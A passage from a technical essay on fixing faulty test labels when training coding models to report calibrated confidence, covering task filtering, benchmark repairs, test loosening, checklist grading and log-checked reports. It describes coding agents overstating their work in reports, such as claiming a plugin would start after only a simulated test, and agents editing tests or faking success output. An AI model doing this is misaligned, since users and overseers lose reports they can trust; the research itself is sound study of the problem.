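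The reply holds when the tests encode something the people involved want and the model infers it from evidence it would also have in a new project. Working out from the scikit-learn code that the maintainers would rather deprecate `copy` is good engineering judgement, and the same skill would be just as useful in a project the model had never seen.

The argument fails when the required detail is arbitrary, like the name `get_annotation`, or unwanted, like the misspelled message. It also fails when the model recalls the detail from memory, because remembering an old Django release doesn't help it interpret a new user's request. The argument is weakest when the tests contradict the user's words. On pylint-4661, a model that correctly predicts the test will put the files in the cache directory instead of the place the user named.

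A model should not give the user only a high confidence score, even when its guess is useful. If a user complains that the code ignores `copy` and the model responds by deprecating `copy`, it should say that it chose a different fix from the one the complaint suggests, and explain why. RLCR does not reward the model for saying this.

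## Removing, repairing or replacing the faulty labels

### Leaving faulty tasks out

The simplest remedy is to leave faulty tasks out of training, which requires finding them first. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team finds them with an AI agent that works inside a copy of each task's repository. The agent reads the description and the tests, runs commands, and judges whether the description is clear enough to work from and whether the tests match it. It can mark tests as too lenient as well as too strict, so the filter also catches tasks likely to produce false positives. The team runs the agent several times on each task and takes a majority vote.

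Some faults are easy to see. One description is just "do-while loop", but its tests also check an unrelated operator. Another refers the reader to comments in a private Slack channel.

The team compared the agent's verdicts with human annotations. The best version, which had seen worked examples and the reference fix, judged whether tests match descriptions with a precision of 76 per cent and a recall of 87 per cent. If these figures treat well-matched tasks as the positives, as seems likely from the labels, about a quarter of the tasks it accepted were not well matched, and it rejected about one in eight of the tasks that were. On clarity, its precision was higher, at 100 per cent, and its recall slightly lower, at 83 per cent.

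Tasks that a Qwen model never solved were much more likely to be low-quality than tasks it usually solved, consistent with what Zhang and colleagues found in SWE-Gym. A trainer who keeps the hardest tasks because they look challenging may therefore be selecting faulty tasks.

The Qwen Team then trained a model with and without the filter. The filtered run did better on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro and about the same on SWE-bench Verified. This is evidence that filtering helps a model learn to write code under a pass-or-fail reward. The experiment didn't measure stated confidence, and a filter that misses many mismatched tasks would leave some of the harm to calibration.

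Filtering also changes which tasks remain. *Longtail-SWE* (Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026), a benchmark for 13 less widely tested programming languages, cites an earlier benchmark's observation that requiring clear descriptions and unambiguous tests favours small code changes. Only 68 of its 202 tasks would have survived the older pipeline, which filtered out tasks instead of repairing them. Filtering hurts self-assessment too, because users send vague requests and a model trained only on clear ones has had no practice at predicting its success on vague ones.

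### Why the passes have to go too

Discarding only the failures of a distrusted test teaches the model to be certain that patches will pass it, because only passing labels remain. This happens even if the test is overly strict and the patches that pass it are probably valid.

Suppose a model submits 100 patches for a faulty task. Forty pass, and all of those are valid. Sixty fail, of which 30 are valid. The model can't tell in advance which patches will pass, so its best report is the share of passes among the labels it trains on:

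| What the trainer keeps | Passes | Failures | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the original labels | 40 | 60 | 0.40 |
| Only the passes | 40 | 0 | 1.00 |
| All the labels, after correcting the false negatives | 70 | 30 | 0.70 |
| None of the labels | 0 | 0 | Depends on other tasks |

Every label in the second row is correct. The error comes from using the outcome to choose which labels to keep. It is as large as the error it replaces, since 1.00 is 0.30 above 0.70 and 0.40 is 0.30 below it, but the model is now overconfident.

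Dropping the failures from a faulty task can also distort the model's reports on sound tasks. Suppose the model also submits 100 patches for a task with fair tests, 70 patches pass, and the model can't tell the two tasks apart. After the trainer drops the 60 failures from the faulty task, 110 of the remaining 140 labels are passes. The model then earns the most reward by reporting 0.79 confidence on both tasks, although only 70 per cent of the patches for each are valid.

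Both kinds of label must therefore be removed, along with the whole group of attempts at the task. A less drastic option is to keep the task for teaching the model to write code and switch off only the Brier term, for both passes and failures. The stated probability then doesn't affect the reward for that task, so the faulty labels don't distort the model's predictions. However, the pass-or-fail term still favours patches that match the unstated detail.

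### Adding the missing requirement

Repair keeps the task and removes the mismatch. For SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues reviewed all 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, repaired 391 and discarded 89. Of the repairs, 228 concerned the grading software or the environment, and 119 dealt with tests that require something the description never states. Most of these 119 repairs added a short detail to the description, such as an exact value, a string, an order or a function signature.

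The engineers required each description to state any behaviour that a hidden test checks, but not how the reference fix produces it. They did not change tests to suit a description. They discarded a task if a test checked how the developers happened to write their fix, because stating that requirement in the description would give the solution away. A test like pylint's, which imports `get_annotation` by name, is a borderline case because the name is easy to state, but stating it reveals part of the design.

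One of the repaired tasks comes from vuls, a program that scans computers for security problems. The agent has to list the applications installed on a Mac, including one whose name can't be read. Agents used its folder name, "Sample.app", but the hidden test required "Sample". No configuration had solved the original task. After an instruction to remove the ".app" ending was added to the description, all five systems tested solved it. In a set of 27 tasks with repaired descriptions, 18 had not been solved by any original configuration. After the repairs, all the frontier systems solved 15.

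That comparison is more informative than the overall scores because the best published scores on the original benchmark and on V2 involve different models, numbers of tasks and grading software.

To check a repair, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix wrote a solution from the edited description. The repair counted only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This is a good way to catch a missing requirement, but it tries only one solution. If the tests still reject a fifth of valid solutions, a valid solution has a four in five chance of passing, which would leave the fault undetected.

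The check can't detect a description that reveals too much of the solution, because the extra detail makes the tests easier to pass. Dan and colleagues found 22 tasks where this was the main fault. One description, for the email service Tutanota, told the agent which error-handling block to change and in which function. The engineers rewrote it to say which error the rest of the application should receive. A model that is told what to change can rightly be confident in its patch, but its correct prediction isn't evidence that it can judge code it had to design itself.

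Adding requirements to a task description changes the task, even when they are well written. Wu and colleagues distinguish resolving an original issue from resolving a curated specification, and recommend that benchmarks report the source and date of added requirements. A model can be well calibrated on curated descriptions and still be overconfident when a user leaves out the same details.

The work takes a lot of engineers' time. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the 200 tasks that the last automated audits flagged, about two hours per task. Zhang and colleagues' sample suggests that 55 per cent of SWE-Gym's 2,438 tasks are faulty. Reviewing that many at the same rate would take about 2,700 hours.

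Another group's repair, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, was smaller. According to Aggarwal and Hu, it revised 102 of 119 tasks that had been publicly reported as faulty, 75 of them because the tests were too narrow. Dan and colleagues note that the group checked its revisions with trial runs by models instead of blind human solutions. The group also blocked websites where agents could find the published fixes. After that, 186 of one model's passes became failures, and only 15 results changed the other way. These changes mostly concern leaked solutions, so they don't measure the effect of the revised tasks, but they suggest that cleaning up a benchmark can expose more undeserved passes than undeserved failures.

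### Loosening the test

The alternative is to leave the request as the user wrote it and change the test. A trainer can run a new test on stored patches, whereas rewriting the request would require new attempts. Changing the test also avoids giving the model information that a real user would have left out.

Dobrovolskii and colleagues repair both tests and task descriptions. A model attempts the task, and a judge model reads the attempt, the description, the tests and the reference fix to decide whether the solver or the task was at fault. A third model then rewrites the tests or adds a clarification at the end of the description. The cycle repeats until three different judge models accept the task, which took a median of four rounds.

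For 63 of the finished tasks, the repairs left the description unchanged, so any change in score came from the tests. Claude Opus 5.5 had made three attempts at each task. Its success rate on the same patches was 29.1 per cent under the old tests and 67.2 per cent under the new ones, a gain equal to 54 per cent of its original failures. For Qwen 3.8 27B, a much weaker model, the rate rose from 15.2 to 31.0 per cent, a gain equal to 19 per cent of its failures. This is the pattern to expect if a stronger model's failed patches are more often valid.

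The new tests are also imperfect. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the models that helped to refine the tasks after the first evaluation, so the tests may favour its interpretation of the tasks. Dobrovolskii and colleagues acknowledge that models involved in the construction may benefit.

They also had two engineers review 65 tasks from various stages of the process. At first, the engineers agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict (a Cohen's kappa of 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement), mostly because each missed faults that the other found. After discussion, they judged 51 tasks faulty and 14 sound. The judge models flagged 49 of the 51 faulty tasks but also rejected 7 of the 14 sound ones. Such false alarms would discard good data if the judges were used as a filter, and in a repair process they lead to unnecessary edits, each of which can damage a fair test.

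A bad repair usually leaves a test that lets wrong patches through, as forced loosening did in the regrading experiment. To catch this, a trainer can check the new test against patches known to be wrong, as well as against the old code and the reference fix. Dobrovolskii and colleagues say that SWE-ABS, the set of stronger tests mentioned earlier, was built by making deliberate changes to correct fixes, then relaxing tests that rejected harmless changes and adding tests to catch harmful ones.

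Repairing only the strict tests can even make some predictions worse. The earlier estimates for top agents were that the tests rejected 13 per cent of valid patches and accepted 47 per cent of invalid ones. If a trainer removed every false negative and left the false positives alone, the best reports would change as follows:

| Chance that the patch is valid | Best report before | Best report after |
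|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

The report on the good patch becomes slightly more accurate, but the report on the doubtful patch becomes less accurate. Loosening tests can only turn failures into passes, so a trainer who only loosens tests will make the model more confident everywhere.

Automatic loosening takes few model calls. Aggarwal and Hu needed 110 for 108 tasks, at about 7,000 tokens each, plus the computing time for running the tests.

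### Asking more than one question

Asking the model for separate probabilities that its code meets the description and that it passes the tests could be useful in training as well as in measurement. A trainer could also ask the model which reading of the description it chose.

*TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, gives an example involving log widgets in Textual, a Python library for building programs that run in a terminal. These widgets display a growing list of messages and should leave the view where it is if a user scrolls away from the newest entries. A new flag, `is_following_end`, indicates whether the widget is following the end of the log. The task description doesn't specify the flag's value when the log is still empty and automatic scrolling is off. A developer might set it to true because an empty log is already at its end, or to false because the widget won't scroll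 to new entries.

A model that chose the second reading could answer three questions:

| Question | Answer | What the hidden tests can score |
|---|---|---|
| Does the patch do what was asked, on the reading you chose? | 0.9 | Only errors in behaviour that the tests cover |
| Which reading did you choose? | With automatic scrolling off, the flag starts as false | Nothing, because both readings pass |
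| Will the hidden tests pass? | 0.9 | The whole answer |

The official tests check the flag's starting value only with automatic scrolling on, where the two readings agree. Suppose they also checked it with automatic scrolling off and required it to be true. A model that thinks the tests are equally likely to use either reading should answer 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to the last question. When the patch fails, it loses 0.20 instead of the 0.81 for a single report of 0.9. Its first answer can stay at 0.9, and the trainer shouldn't score that answer against this test.

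Another way to score the reading would be to add a short test that creates an empty log with automatic scrolling off and checks the flag. This would show whether the patch does what the model says it does. *TestJack* generates such tests and reports that they help locate gaps in descriptions. It counts 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, as having underspecified descriptions.

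Users care most about the first question, which is also the hardest to train. The model's answers to it must be scored to stay accurate. If a trainer scores them only on tasks with fair and thorough tests, the first and last questions have the same correct answer, so the model could give the same number for both. To learn the difference, the model also needs some tasks with unfair tests, where people have regraded the patches against the description. Asking the questions separately therefore reduces regrading but doesn't eliminate it.

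Nobody appears to have trained a coding model with questions split in this way. The stated interpretation would be useful even if it weren't scored, because a user who sees "the flag starts as false" can correct it in a sentence. If the user is available beforehand, asking a clarifying question is better.

### Checking the report against the record

Some of an agent's claims about its work can be checked without deciding whether the patch is valid. For example, the log of its commands shows whether "I ran the tests and they passed" is true, regardless of how the patch does on the hidden tests. An honest report can then earn credit even when the patch fails an unfair test.

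Such a reward would have many errors to correct. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from real conversations between developers and agents in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. In 37 per cent of the reports, at least one claim contradicted the agent's records or went beyond what they supported. In a separate collection of 339 disputed claims that agents later admitted or corrected, 69 per cent overstated how much the work had achieved.

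Agents that overstated their results had often done real work. One agent rebuilt a plugin and ran a start-up test with a simulated client, which finished in 19 milliseconds. It then told the user that the plugin should start normally, but the plugin hung when the user tried it. The agent should have said that the plugin started with a simulated client and that nobody had yet tried it in the real program.

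Yang and colleagues built a detector from GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in an agent's report with the preceding log. It found 87 per cent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 per cent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. That is accurate enough to help a reviewer, but using the detector as a reward would create new false negatives, because it wrongly flagged about 2.2 per cent of faithful claims. The reports it checked contained nearly six claims on average. If these errors were independent, it would flag about one in eight reports of that length containing only faithful claims. In one case, an agent said that an installation command had created a file, which that command normally does, and the detector flagged the claim because nobody had confirmed it.

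A reward for avoiding false claims also favours saying little. Yang and colleagues propose testing such a reward with three reports on the same work, one overstated, one faithful and one hedged throughout. All three should get the same credit for the code, but the faithful one should score best for reporting. They also warn that a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it. They haven't tried the detector in training.

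To avoid using a model as the judge, *Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026) uses a separate program, which the agent can't reach, to record every command, its result and the state of the files. The program signs each entry so that later changes would be visible. In one task, which resembles the problem of an unfair test, the agent has to write code that sorts software version numbers according to written rules. One of the 17 tests it can see fails for every correct solution because the test's data contradict the rules. The agent must end its report with a line naming the last test command and stating whether it passed or failed, and for correct code the honest answer is "failed".

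The reward has three requirements: the code must pass separate hidden checks, the test files must be unchanged, and the report must match the signed record. An agent that writes correct code and reports that the faulty test failed gets full marks. One that edits the test or prints a fake success message gets nothing. Claude Opus 5.5 earned the full reward in all 16 attempts. On an earlier version of the task, a small Qwen model wrote code that failed in all three attempts, but two of its reports truthfully said so. Those attempts still score 0 by default, because Ghosh requires all three conditions to be met. A trainer who wants to reward honest reports whether or not the code passes would have to score the report separately, which the published scores allow.

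The recording uses three extra containers (isolated environments for running software) per attempt and adds some work after every command, but scoring requires no further model calls. Ghosh hasn't trained a model on these tasks, and the scheme checks only the structured lines of a report.

Neither approach can catch a sincere mistake. An agent may run its own tests, see them pass, report this accurately and believe that the patch works, even though the tests missed the case that mattered. BOBA-Bench and FeatureArc suggest that this is common. The record can show what the agent did and saw, but "this patch fixes the issue" is a claim about the code, and scoring it still requires a trustworthy label.

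### Grading with a checklist

Labels could instead come from a checklist written from the task and the repository. Gerek and colleagues used such checklists to score 7,291 patches from 15 systems on SWE-bench Verified. Their checklists gave full marks to nine rejected patches for Django's date widget. Given a passing and a failing patch for the same task, the checklist ranked the passing one higher about 83 per cent of the time, counting ties as half.

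In some of the disagreements, the tests were wrong. The issue in django-14122 asked Django to stop using a model's default ordering when it groups database results. One patch also stopped Django from using an ordering that the programmer had explicitly requested. The patch passed the tests, but the checklist caught the regression and gave the patch 0.083. That score is only partly right, because other checklist items required the developers' own mechanism or marked behaviour that the patch had preserved as missing.

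In other cases, the checklist adds errors. The judge model reads the patch without running it, and it gave 0.943 to an Astropy patch with a malformed line that stopped the code from loading. On django-10914, four patches consisted of the same one-line change. Three scored 0.76 and the other 0.24, so a trainer who counted anything above 0.5 as valid would have labeled three of the identical patches valid and the fourth invalid. Writing a new checklist for the same task changed a patch's score by about 0.11 on average.

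The scores also favour patches that resemble the reference fix. On the checklist, passing patches that looked like the developers' code ranked above failing ones 87 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for passing patches that didn't. This may be partly due to unnecessary items on the list, or to a model's memory of the original fix. In training, it would encourage the model to guess what the developers wrote, as overly specific tests already do, though less strongly.

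A trainer also cannot put the score directly into the Brier formula, because a score of 0.8 means that the patch meets an estimated 80 per cent of the weighted requirements, not that it has an 80 per cent chance of being valid. The reference fixes averaged 0.81, so a model that was certain its patch was as good as the developers' would then do best by reporting about 0.81.

The method may be more useful for finding faulty tests than for replacing them. A checklist costs about 25 cents per task and half a cent per patch. If many different patches get high scores and all of them fail, as on the date widget task, a person should look at the test. Gerek and colleagues counted 645 failing patches that scored at least as high as the average passing one, or 18 per cent of all failures. Some of these are false negatives and others are bad patches that the checklist scored too high, but people would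 have far fewer patches to review than if they checked all 3,606 failures.
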